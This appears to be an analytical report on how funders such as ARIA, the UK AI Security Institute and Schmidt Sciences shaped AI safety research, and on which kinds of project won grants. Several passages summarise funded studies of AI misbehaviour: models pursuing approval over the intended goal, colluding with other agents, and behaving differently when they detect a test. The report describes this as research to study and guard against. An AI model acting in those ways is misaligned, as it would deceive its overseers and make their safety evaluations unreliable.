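ARIA's last suggestion was about distribution. It expected successful systems to automate valuable work, and asked how to ensure that the benefits are "justly redistributed across society" and how to limit harms such as unemployment. It mentioned insurance for particular occupations as one possible answer. The AI Security Institute did not ask so directly in its calls who gains and who loses. ARIA also accepted philosophical or strategic insights as results, alongside mathematical theories, algorithms and decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws, so a political philosopher could apply without promising to produce software.

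Every project had to serve the programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) told applicants to explain how their problem was "plausibly critical to the success of Safeguarded AI". ARIA would judge projects by how far they shaped the design and use of its systems. It left studies of the systems' effects on society to the second phase because the systems did not yet exist. A scholar could therefore seek funding to study how to share the gains from automated control of a power grid, but would have struggled to get funding to study whether the public wanted such control at all.

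ARIA chose six teams, the most the call allowed:

| Organisation | Lead | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI | Cullen O'Keefe | Law-following AI |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe | Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society |
| Centre for Future Generations | Alex Petropoulos | AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Aviv Ovadya | Deliberative AI Specifications and Infrastructure |
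| University of Warwick | Markus Brill | Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems |
| University of Birmingham and CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe and Yang Zhang | Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification |

ARIA described the projects' intended outputs as deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematical constructions that developers could apply directly. Most of the titles concern rules or collective choice, so ARIA did fund work on political questions. The exception is the Birmingham project, which is about how to verify a system's safety without exposing private information. None of the titles mentions jobs, insurance or the sharing of benefits. ARIA need not disclose unsuccessful bids, so it is unclear whether proposals on redistribution were rejected or none were submitted.

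### The power of a programme director

In conventional peer review, academics from the relevant field assess each proposal, a panel ranks the proposals, and the funder usually pays for those at the top. ARIA relies much more on one person, the programme director, who designs the programme and then "directs the review, selection, and funding of a portfolio of projects", according to the TA1.4 call. Experts from inside and outside the agency give their opinions, and the director must justify the choices to colleagues, but the reviewers' scores do not determine which projects are funded.

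ARIA makes its final selection by how well the whole portfolio serves the programme's goals, which also gives the director a different aim from a panel's. An excellent proposal can be rejected because it duplicates another or does not fit the programme's thesis. ARIA expects proposals to be uneven, so a proposal with one outstanding strength and obvious weaknesses has a better chance than it would with a panel that averages its scores.

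The director's influence continues after the award. Winners negotiate their activities, milestones and budgets with the programme team, which meets them every quarter, and ARIA can redirect or end a project that misses its agreed criteria. Dalrymple thought it might make sense for the mathematicians in TA1.1 to change problems every quarter or even every month. Academics who accept such a grant agree to more steering than most conventional grants require.

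This arrangement makes political research unusually dependent on the interests of one or two people. ARIA describes Dalrymple as a software engineer with a multidisciplinary scientific background. Nora Ammann, who became director in 2026, had founded an organisation that brought AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. TA1.4 shows that leaders with such backgrounds can make room for the social sciences. But a political scientist seeking ARIA funding has to persuade a director that the project advances a technical plan, rather than convince other political scientists that the question is worth asking, as a social science council would require.

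The argument for the model is that a director can support an idea most reviewers would dismiss, and can stop spending when circumstances change, which ARIA soon had reason to do.

### The change of direction

Applications for the £18 million machine-learning award closed on 1 October 2025, and by 28 November ARIA had abandoned the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recounts telling Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so late, but agreed, and the chief executive did too on a call soon afterwards. A conventional research council would have found it hard to cancel a competition of that size in a few conversations.

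Dalrymple's main reason was the speed of AI progress. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same trend. ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop skills that Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire soon. A 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which ARIA cited in its 2026 cybersecurity call, supports that judgement. Off-the-shelf models wrote programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness for 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in a harder case.

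ARIA's other reason, given in a new thesis published in May 2026, was political. It thought that a timely international consensus had become less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient instead. Dalrymple had hoped that a successful demonstration would lead the main players in AI to agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. The original thesis supported this hope with a simple game-theoretic model. In the model, the players currently expected this approach to take 30 years of research and earn 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, which made an agreement unattractive. If the programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, the players would be in a "stag hunt", a game in which each does best by cooperating as long as the others do too.

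The programme depended on that hope, which rested on assumptions about how states and companies respond to evidence. Political scientists could have helped to test those assumptions, but in the TA1.4 call ARIA did not list this among the problems it most wanted social scientists to study. It mentioned geopolitical structures only among the other topics that applicants might propose.

ARIA put the £18 million into TA1 to build a broader set of tools for mathematical proof, and did not divide the sum among the strands in its new thesis. It also cancelled the second phase of TA3, which would have funded full products in fields such as energy. ARIA added, about the cancellation, that events had disproved its assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

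The effect on researchers depended on where they worked in the programme:

- Teams in TA1 kept their contracts, funding and objectives.
- Teams in the first phase of TA3 could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few of them. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.
- Up to five teams had received money for three and a half months to prepare bids for the £18 million. They were left with no award to win.

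The new priority was cybersecurity. AI was making it easier to find weaknesses in software, and ARIA argued that AI could also make it easier to prove software free of certain kinds of weakness. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, had taken about 27 person-years. In the £20 million call of May 2026, ARIA offered to fund teams, typically of two to four people, to work in eight-week cycles. Each team would spend six weeks building and verifying a component, one week letting an independent team attack it, and the last week choosing a new target, which ARIA had to approve. Successful applicants would hear by 31 July and start on 1 September, which again favoured groups that already had staff.

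The choice also matched the experience of ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher. She had led a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, that produced verified software which withstood attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Dalrymple cited that programme as a precedent in November 2025, shortly before Fisher took over, but it is unclear whether her appointment influenced the choice.

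TA1.4 continued after the change but lost part of its purpose. ARIA had suggested that the new machine-learning organisation could adopt decision procedures from TA1.4 in its bylaws, and that TA1.4 teams could test its governance for weaknesses. Once ARIA cancelled the organisation, researchers on projects such as the one on governance models for AI developers had to look outside the programme for users.

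In its new thesis, ARIA still asked how to share benefits broadly and how people could challenge decisions. It left out the go/no-go decisions on releases that it had earlier wanted stakeholders to make. It also added the question of how one organisation can trust another's proof without seeing the other's confidential data, which is largely a problem for cryptographers.

The six projects were due to finish around September 2026, when ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed TA1.4 as a strand of the programme. ARIA had expected to open the second phase, on the effects of its systems on society, in late 2026. But the new thesis describes TA1 as fully funded and does not mention that phase. In early December 2026, the only open call on ARIA's programme page was for cybersecurity. The postponed £1 million was the part of the programme best suited to a study of who gains and who loses.

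### Who took part

The programme attracted far more mathematicians and computer scientists than governance scholars. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards for the theory strand. By August 2026 it listed 22 theory projects, of which 15 were still active and 16 were led by researchers at universities. Their subjects include probability, program verification and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about how structures combine. One project applies philosophy to category theory, but no project title refers to political or distributive questions.

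Only two of the six teams in TA1.4 had leads at universities. The Warwick team works on social choice, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Giacobbe of the Birmingham team also leads a project in the theory strand. The people closest to AI governance worked at non-academic organisations focused on law, policy and democracy. ARIA had hoped to fund academic groups in the social sciences, but its awards put few university scholars of politics, law or economics in leading roles. Team members may have come from a wider range of departments than their leads.

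ARIA's programme most likely selected these governance specialists rather than changing the direction of their research. Their organisations already worked on law, policy or democracy, and ARIA's criteria favoured applicants who knew the problem well and had their own motivation to solve it. The programme more plausibly redirected the mathematicians. ARIA said it was entering a field with very little research under way, and titles such as "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI" suggest that theorists were applying existing tools to a new purpose, though applicants may choose titles to suit a funder.

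There is little reason to think that the programme displaced political research. Few specialists in category theory would otherwise have studied inequality or the power of AI companies. ARIA was also unlikely to spend the £59 million on such studies, because it exists to fund scientific and technical capabilities. Without Safeguarded AI, it would probably have funded another technical programme, perhaps one that included no social science.

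## What Schmidt Sciences and joint funders asked for

Schmidt Sciences excluded policy and governance research from its first AI safety call in 2024 and from the calls that followed. The first call fits the critics' description most closely, because it was almost entirely about evaluation. By 2026 the organisation had widened its interests to include why AI systems misbehave and how to correct them. Most joint calls were also technical, and one excluded work on the concentration of power even if the proposed remedy was technical. Canada's programme and the governance call run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had more room for other disciplines.

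### The calls of 2024 and 2025

*SAFE-AI* (2024), Schmidt Sciences' draft agenda for its first call, argued that researchers were publishing many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but seldom gave a scientific basis for them. New models also quickly made them obsolete. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that would outlast the next generation of models. It asked how to detect that a model had already seen the test questions in its training data, whether results from small models also hold for large ones, and how to ensure that one model marks another's answers fairly.

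The funder excluded "ethics, policy, and governance research" from the call, describing these as "hugely important issues" that it and others would support through separate grants. It also excluded much technical work, including red-teaming, new methods of making models safer, and research on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The call therefore sought evaluation research more than technical safety research in general.

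The Computing Community Consortium, an American computing research group, advertised the call and told applicants to build on their existing work. That instruction favours choosing researchers already doing relevant work over persuading others to change topics. But Schmidt Sciences also wanted to enlarge the academic community in technical AI safety, which required some people to move into the field or begin their careers there.

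Schmidt Sciences announced the 27 winners in February 2025, said it planned further calls, and opened one the next month. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) offered up to $500,000 for projects on "reasoning" models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. Researchers could now propose ways to make models safer as well as test them. Schmidt Sciences again excluded "policy, regulatory, and governance frameworks". It asked for results within 12 to 18 months and considered applicants' track records, which gave researchers who already worked on language models an advantage.

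### The 2026 agenda

The 2026 call was for a programme now named the Science of Trustworthy AI. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in upper-tier projects, which would receive $1 million to $5 million over one to three years, and gave priority to those that would be a primary focus for the lead researcher. A professor who won such a grant would have less time for other subjects, so the money could displace other research even if no university cut a post.

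Schmidt Sciences organised the agenda around three aims:

- **Misalignment.** Researchers would study why AI systems end up pursuing something other than what people intended. One cause is a poor objective. For example, a developer wants a chatbot to be helpful but trains it to win users' approval. Another is that several behaviours can fit the training data equally well, and the system may learn one that goes wrong in new conditions. Schmidt Sciences wanted early signs that would predict such failures.
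- **Measurement and interventions.** Researchers would develop tests that predict how a system behaves in use, and training methods that change what it learns as well as what it says. They could also study whether a model acts differently when it detects a test.
- **Oversight of very capable systems.** Researchers would look for ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot check directly, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This aim also covered the risks of many AI systems interacting, including collusion.

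Schmidt Sciences ended the agenda with a list of topics it would not consider, including "Policy and AI governance" and "Fairness, accountability, and bias research not tied to the questions in the agenda". Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), however, defined the "policy-adjacent work" the funder would reject as research "focused on advocating for specific policy or legislation". This exclusion is much narrower, and American charities face legal limits on lobbying anyway. A careful applicant would probably have followed the agenda and avoided policy altogether.

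Legal and social research could qualify only if it helped answer a technical question. Schmidt Sciences compared misalignment to the gaps that lawyers leave in contracts, so a contract scholar might have helped study how a model should act when its instructions do not cover a situation. A psychologist could have examined how human biases affect the people who supervise AI. The agenda also includes questions about interventions that preserve human agency and about tracing an AI agent's actions to an accountable person or organisation. A comparison of national AI laws or a study of how automation affects wages would not have qualified. Reviewers also looked for "relevant technical expertise", so most lawyers and social scientists would have needed technical partners.

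### Construct validity and predictive validity

Schmidt Sciences warned applicants in 2026 that it often rejected proposals for benchmarks that lacked "a credible validity argument". A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and predictive validity if its results forecast what will happen in real use.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI systems, A and B, to answer patients' questions. Its managers worry about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They find a benchmark of 1,000 medical questions in which the user insists on a wrong answer. A makes 100 errors and B makes 60, so B appears less sycophantic. A researcher then repeats the questions without the user pushing a wrong answer.

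| System | Errors without pressure | Errors with pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 60 | 50 |

Pressure added 10 errors for A and 50 for B. B had scored well because it knew more medicine, so the original score had poor construct validity as a measure of sycophancy. The difference between the two rounds is a better measure, and it reverses the ranking.

The hospital next tries both systems with patients, and reviewers read 500 conversations per system in which a patient disputed a correct answer. System A abandons the correct answer in 40 of them (8%) and system B in 15 (3%). The improved score was better for A, the worse system in this trial, perhaps because real patients keep arguing over many messages and the benchmark allowed only one. The score measured a real tendency but had poor predictive validity for this use, although establishing that properly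 would require comparing many more systems.

Schmidt Sciences also wanted tests that remain informative when developers train their systems to pass them. If a developer trained a medical AI system on the benchmark questions, its score could improve while its behaviour with patients stayed the same.

### Measurement and political decisions

Better measurement helps people who have to make political decisions about AI. Without a valid test, a hospital would have to trust developers' claims, and a regulator could not enforce a limit on the rate of sycophantic answers. Legislators are also harder to mislead when they understand what a test score can show. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, warns against concluding from a high score on mathematics olympiad problems that a system reasons like an expert, since expertise also requires common sense and adaptability.

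But the hospital cannot tell from the 3% figure whether misleading that many patients is acceptable, or whether it should employ more nurses instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE* treats such questions, including "whether an AI system should be used at all" and for what purpose, as matters of legitimacy. In its 2024 agenda, Schmidt Sciences asked how to set thresholds for the capabilities that researchers test, and complained that people did so "only by intuition". Researchers can improve on intuition by estimating the harm each possible threshold would lead to, but choosing one is still a political judgement, like setting the blackout limit in ARIA's grid example. When researchers or companies make that judgement themselves and present it as a scientific result, they replace a political decision with measurement.

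Choosing what to measure also has political effects. If the hospital has a good test for sycophancy but none for how well the systems serve patients who speak little English, managers will tend to buy the less sycophantic system. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which Schmidt Sciences cites in its agenda, uses the term "consequential validity" for whether an evaluation accounts for the real-world effects of interpreting and using a test. One question it raises is whether an emphasis on olympiad problems narrows AI research and leads people to overlook other kinds of reasoning. Schmidt Sciences named construct and predictive validity among its goals but not consequential validity, which political and social researchers are best placed to study.

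### Calls by several funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened its call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), two months before the UK created the taskforce that became AISI. NSF partnered with Open Philanthropy and a related foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the programme, which had a planned budget of $20 million over two years. NSF asked for methods of showing that systems built with machine learning are safe even in rare and unexpected conditions. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

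NSF required every team to supply and validate a technique for establishing how safe a system is. This shut out most political scientists, although NSF did not list policy research as out of scope. NSF chose the winners, and its partners could observe the reviews but not vote, so Open Philanthropy influenced the research mainly by helping to create a programme on this subject. According to the National Science Foundation's *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*, the first awards went to 11 projects, all technical, on subjects such as self-driving cars and power systems.

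AI companies paid for some safety research more directly. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences. The fund has more than $10 million and exists partly to support independent, standardised evaluations of the most advanced models (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In late 2024 it called for research proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

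The agent call, AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), has a section headed "Agent governance infrastructure" that describes technical work on cryptographic identities for AI agents and ways to detect tampering with them. Counting calls by searching for the word "governance" would therefore overestimate how much political research the funders wanted.

The fund told applicants that it was independent of its donors and would not reject proposals for criticising them. At the time, an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the money. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the same four companies, took over managing the remaining money. This does not show that the companies have influenced any award. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, chosen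 from over 100 proposals. Only four were universities, which limits how far this fund could have steered academics.

Canada's programme, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute runs through the research organisation CIFAR, was broader. Brooks reported that its four projects for the Alignment Project brought the total to sixteen. In November 2025 CIFAR launched research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, a distributive question. In March 2026 it awarded more than $1 million for sociotechnical problems in AI safety, about as much as it had committed to the four alignment projects in February. A government-backed safety programme could evidently fund technical alignment and social research as parts of the same field.

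The newest joint call went in the other direction. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of AI agents that belong to different people or companies (Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026)). Two agents that each behave well alone might still collude on prices, or might set off a chain of failures across a market. The funders wanted four kinds of work:

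- realistic simulations in which many agents interact
- theories and tests of how groups of agents behave
- stronger systems for establishing agents' identities, reputations and commitments
- ways to detect and control harmful behaviour by groups

Several of these subjects have obvious political aspects. A reputation system for AI agents, for example, could determine which businesses can trade. But in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders excluded "agentic inequality and power concentration", saying that technical efforts to reduce disparities in who can deploy capable agents "constitute a distinct agenda". They also excluded AI for democratic institutions, and policy-oriented or philosophical work with neither a technical element nor a plausible route to technical use.

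The exclusion of inequality supports the critics more clearly than anything else in these texts. Funders usually have a practical reason to separate technical from non-technical proposals, since reviewers in one field may judge the other badly. That reason does not apply to a computer science project to give small firms access to agents as capable as a large company's. The funders turned that project away because of its subject. Still, a narrow call makes proposals easier to judge and may produce more coherent results, and these funders were equally strict about purely technical work on single agents.

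| Call | Grant size | Policy, legal or social research |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 to 2024 | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5m for larger projects | Not excluded by name, but each project had to supply a safety technique |
| AI Safety Fund, agents, December 2024 | Up to $500,000 | Technical projects only |
| CIFAR, alignment projects, February 2026 | $165,000 a year | Separate awards for sociotechnical work |
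| Multi-agent call, June 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1m | Excluded without a technical element |

### The governance calls

Open Philanthropy also ran a call for work on AI governance, open to individuals and organisations worldwide. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists the call's subjects as technical governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. An academic lawyer or a scholar of international relations could have applied without proposing a new algorithm, which the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund did not allow.

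The call's purpose was narrower than its list of subjects. *Request for Proposals*, a notice of the call on an effective altruism website, describes it as funding for projects that help to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That purpose left more room for political questions than for distributive ones. A study of how a company might use AI to seize political power could fit, but a study of how AI affects call-centre workers' pay would be hard to fit because it involves no catastrophe.

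Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026. It said in its *Request for Proposals* that it expected its total giving to AI governance to grow that year, but wanted its staff to spend more time looking for gaps and filling them. It thought it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when. Academics whom the staff already know may do just as well under this approach, but those outside the donor's networks lost an open way to apply for funding.

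In June 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a call that directly addressed who gains from AI. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the call's budget as $10 million to $30 million and its focus as health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. One example in Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) is helping emerging economies withstand labour-market disruption. The donor would support policy development and practical programmes as well as research. For comparison, Granted AI puts the budget of Coefficient Giving's call for technical safety research at roughly $40 million.

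### Coordination or common views

The funders overlap in money and people. Schmidt Sciences contributed to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project and managed the multi-agent call. ARIA also took part in the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call. When Schmidt Sciences (2025) joined the Alignment Project, it noted that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, and Yoshua Bengio had both received its money for safety research and sat on the project's advisory board. The AI Safety Fund told applicants that it might pass strong proposals to other philanthropists with their permission.

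The answers for applicants in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* define excluded "policy-adjacent work" in the same words Schmidt Sciences had used for its own 2026 call, probably because Schmidt Sciences ran both. The partners said that three papers had inspired the multi-agent call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all of which were helping to fund the research. Academics could also propose questions of their own.

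Other similarities probably reflect common views among computer scientists. NSF argued in 2023 that testing a system on a fixed set of cases gives limited assurance, and ARIA argued much the same in its 2024 thesis. The two had no joint programme, and researchers in machine learning and software verification were familiar with the limits of such testing.

The funders also divided technical subjects among themselves, in at least one case deliberately. Schmidt Sciences left formal verification out of its 2024 agenda partly because ARIA planned to fund it. It also excluded research on biological weapons, but helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which issued a call for biosecurity proposals.

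None of this shows that the funders agreed to keep political research out, since ARIA and the Canadian institute both funded social research in their own programmes while taking part in technical joint calls. But dividing subjects between funders can leave one unfunded if each organisation assumes that another will cover it. Schmidt Sciences named ARIA as the alternative when it excluded formal verification, but it and its partners named no other funder when they excluded the concentration of power two years later.

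## Which projects won grants

AISI's first awards were more technical than its call for proposals, but they did not favour evaluation. Of the 20 projects that won Systemic AI Safety Grants, about half study AI systems themselves and about half study the people and institutions using them. None is mainly about who holds power over AI or who gains from it. The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences' first programme gave out more money and focused much more on technical research.

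### Success rates

The AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for the systemic grants and funded 20. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Schmidt Sciences announced its 27 winners but not how many people had applied.

| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Share of applications funded | Share of shortlist funded |
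|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | Under 7% | 24% |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | About 7% | 59% |
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | Not given | Not given | 27 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Challenge Fund | Over 100 by mid-2025 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Unknown |

Grants from AISI's two schemes were about equally hard to win, but the schemes rejected most applicants at different stages. In the systemic scheme, outside reviewers cut the field to 82, and the expert panel and AISI then rejected three-quarters of those. In the Alignment Project, AISI's own research sponsors eliminated about 87% of applicants in the first stage. Most of the remaining applicants won a grant, so the sponsors' view of what counted as relevant had the most influence on the final list.

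The AI Security Institute's grants page lists no Challenge Fund winners. The government's Contracts Finder notice (2025), last edited that October, showed the fund as closed and listed no award. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the fund's £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects, more than the whole systemic scheme.

### The systemic grants, project by project

The count below puts each project in one category, based on its main question. Technical projects count as evaluation if the researchers mainly measure how an AI system behaves, and as other technical research if they mainly produce a method, a model or software. Projects that need to study the people or organisations using the system count as sociotechnical, unless their main question is political or distributive.

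Each project is categorised by its published description rather than its title if the two conflict. The researchers' departments do not affect the category, because a law professor can help to lead an engineering project. The table lists the first-named lead for each project, and the last column marks projects that were hard to categorise.

| Lead | Subject | Category | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
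| Adel Bibi, Oxford | Safety of AI agents that operate computers | Evaluation | |
| Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Evaluation | |
| Yali Du, King's College London | Cooperation among AI agents | Evaluation | |
| Syed Zaidi, Leeds | AI agents in telecom networks | Evaluation | |
| Shoaib Ehsan, Southampton | Models that can tell where a photo was taken | Evaluation | Sociotechnical |
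| Alexander Serb, Edinburgh | An AI guide to investment strategies | Other technical | |
| Marios Kogias, Imperial | Running AI models on confidential data | Other technical | |
| Michael Bronstein, Oxford | AI agents that check information | Other technical | |
| Qian Lu, Coventry | Synthetic data in developing self-driving vehicles | Other technical | |
| Nick Hawes, Oxford | AI that supports hard choices | Other technical | Sociotechnical |
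| Gina Neff, Queen Mary | Workers' responses to risks from AI | Sociotechnical | Distributive |
| Caitlin Bentley, King's College London | Workforce skills | Sociotechnical | Distributive |
| Brian Sheil, Cambridge | AI in local government | Sociotechnical | Political |
| Alexander Babuta, Alan Turing Institute | Disinformation and public disorder | Sociotechnical | Political |
| Carl Macrae, Nottingham | Investigating AI safety incidents | Sociotechnical | Political |
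| John Keers, Ulster | AI agents in judicial decisions | Sociotechnical | Political or technical |
| Farhana Ferdousi Liza, East Anglia | Resilience and accountability | Sociotechnical | Political or technical |
| Haris Shuaib, Newton's Tree | Language models in clinics | Sociotechnical | Technical |
| Martin Thomson, Health and Safety Executive | AI in hazardous industries | Sociotechnical | Technical |
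| Mark McGill, Glasgow | AI in wearable devices | Sociotechnical | |

Some projects are hard to categorise from their titles. Keers's team might build an AI agent for judges, study how judges use one, or ask whether a court should use one, and each would belong in a different category. Ehsan's title describes assessing and reducing the privacy risks of a type of AI model, which sounds like evaluation, but AISI says the project is developing "sociotechnical solutions". Macrae's project is hard to categorise because investigating incidents helps organisations to learn, but published findings can also help outsiders hold a company to account.

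Reclassifying the hard cases changes the totals considerably. The first recount puts every hard case that could count as social, political or distributive research into that group, and the second does the same for technical research.

| Category | Main count | Social and political recount | Technical recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Other technical | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Sociotechnical | 10 | 5 | 6 |
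| Political | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Distributive | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Evaluation never accounts for more than a quarter of the projects, so this scheme does not fit the claim that AISI's money went mainly to testing AI systems. The critics have a stronger case about power and distribution, because the recount reaches seven social and political projects only by including every study that touches on workers, courts or government, whatever its research question.

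In the main count, half the winning projects are technical, even though AISI's call had ruled out most research on making models themselves safer and suggested mainly social and institutional questions. None of the winning projects' titles is about market structure, insurance pricing, or the concentration of control over food, water and energy, all of which AISI had suggested.

### Workers, skills and local government

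AISI groups three projects under the heading "Protecting workers in AI-driven industries". Their published descriptions cover training, monitoring and safe use but do not mention pay, collective bargaining or ownership.

Neff's "Work for AI Safety" comes closest to a distributive question. The team is investigating how workers can identify and respond to risks from AI in their workplaces, according to the Digital Environment Research Institute's profile of Claudine Tinsman, the project's postdoctoral researcher. Tinsman is working with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main federation of British unions, to design ways to monitor AI at work. The team will turn these into guidance for front-line use. AISI's summary of the worker projects mentions risk training for union workers.

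If a warehouse installed software that sets the pace of work, a union representative with this kind of guidance might notice that injuries rise when the software speeds up the line, and ask managers to slow it down. A distributive study would examine whether the money saved by the faster pace goes to wages, profits or lower prices. Neff's project could indirectly affect how those savings are divided, since good records strengthen a union's position in negotiations. The project also has a political side, because workers who monitor their employer's AI are checking the employer's power.

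The union federation's wider agenda for AI includes "a digital dividend for workers", stronger rights and support for people whose jobs change. AISI's grant paid for work with the TUC on a part of this agenda other than how to share the gains.

AISI describes the second project, led by Bentley with partners from two marine and robotics companies, as work on how automation affects operators' skills. Gordon Meadow of SeaBot Maritime presented it at a military training conference, and the programme entry, ITEC's *Evolving human-AI competencies* (2026), promised "rapid upskilling at every rank" and ways to measure whether training works. The entry focused on making people competent to work with AI rather than on distributive questions, such as who benefits from that competence or whether workers whose skills lose value also lose pay.

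The University of Cambridge's local government project, *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector*, is more about institutions than workers. Between 2018 and 2024 the UK government published around 50 documents on the responsible use of AI in the public sector. The team plans to analyse these documents, find out whether English local authorities know of them and consider them relevant to urban planning, and study how authorities use generative AI in that work. It will then propose a framework for governing that use.

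The team's main research question is how councils can put principles of safety and ethics into practice. A more political project would ask who should have written those principles, or whether residents should be able to stop a council from using AI in planning. The team could still reach political conclusions, because planning decisions affect who gets housing and whose neighbourhood changes, and team member Kwadwo Oti-Sarpong lists discrimination among the risks. At a November 2025 conference that several members helped to organise, speakers discussed how local communities make sense of AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Smart Infrastructure and Construction's *AI on the Frontline*.

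### Disinformation and public disorder

Babuta's project at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is the one that can most plausibly be called political. Stockwell (2025), in *CETaS Public Comment*, confirms that it was part of the systemic grants programme. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that the team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. The team found at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which people had used AI to spread false or inflammatory material.

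*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) covers the wave of riots after the murder of three girls in Southport. It describes AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker. False information about the suspect first appeared on an AI-driven news site with apparently little human editing. The following year, a driver hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade. Inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking advertising or similar revenue, then produced 40% of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker.

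The researchers wanted the government to set thresholds for when such material requires a response, and to arrange in advance how AI companies would share data with it. Both proposals raise political questions, such as who decides when a rumour is dangerous enough for the state to act, and whether people can object when it targets their posts. But Horton presents the thresholds as a tool for the government, and the researchers' main concern as whether it can respond fast enough. By the rule above, this is sociotechnical research on a security problem, though it could reasonably be classed as political under a less strict rule.

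The team also recommended that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, examine the financial incentives behind AI-enabled disinformation. Nothing in the project's title suggests that it would address who profits from harm, so a count based on titles can miss political or distributive findings that emerge during the research.

### Winners of the Alignment Project

AISI says the 60 winners of the Alignment Project work in "mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and more". Of eight example projects, two count as evaluation and six as other technical research under the same rule.

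The evaluation projects study different problems. At the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping are investigating whether AI models can tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests would make most safety evaluations unreliable. In a project described by CIFAR, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is developing statistical methods for estimating the frequency of very rare failures in language models. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations may not appear in a test of ten thousand, but could happen every day in a popular product.

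Four of the other projects concern how AI systems learn:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will emerge.
- Yonatan Kahn at the University of Toronto is using simulated physics data to study learning. Because the researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true patterns in it and can check whether a model has found them.
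- Ben Van Roy is working on a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system.
- John Duchi leads a team, including Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, that is studying what data an AI agent needs if it is to reflect people's honest preferences.

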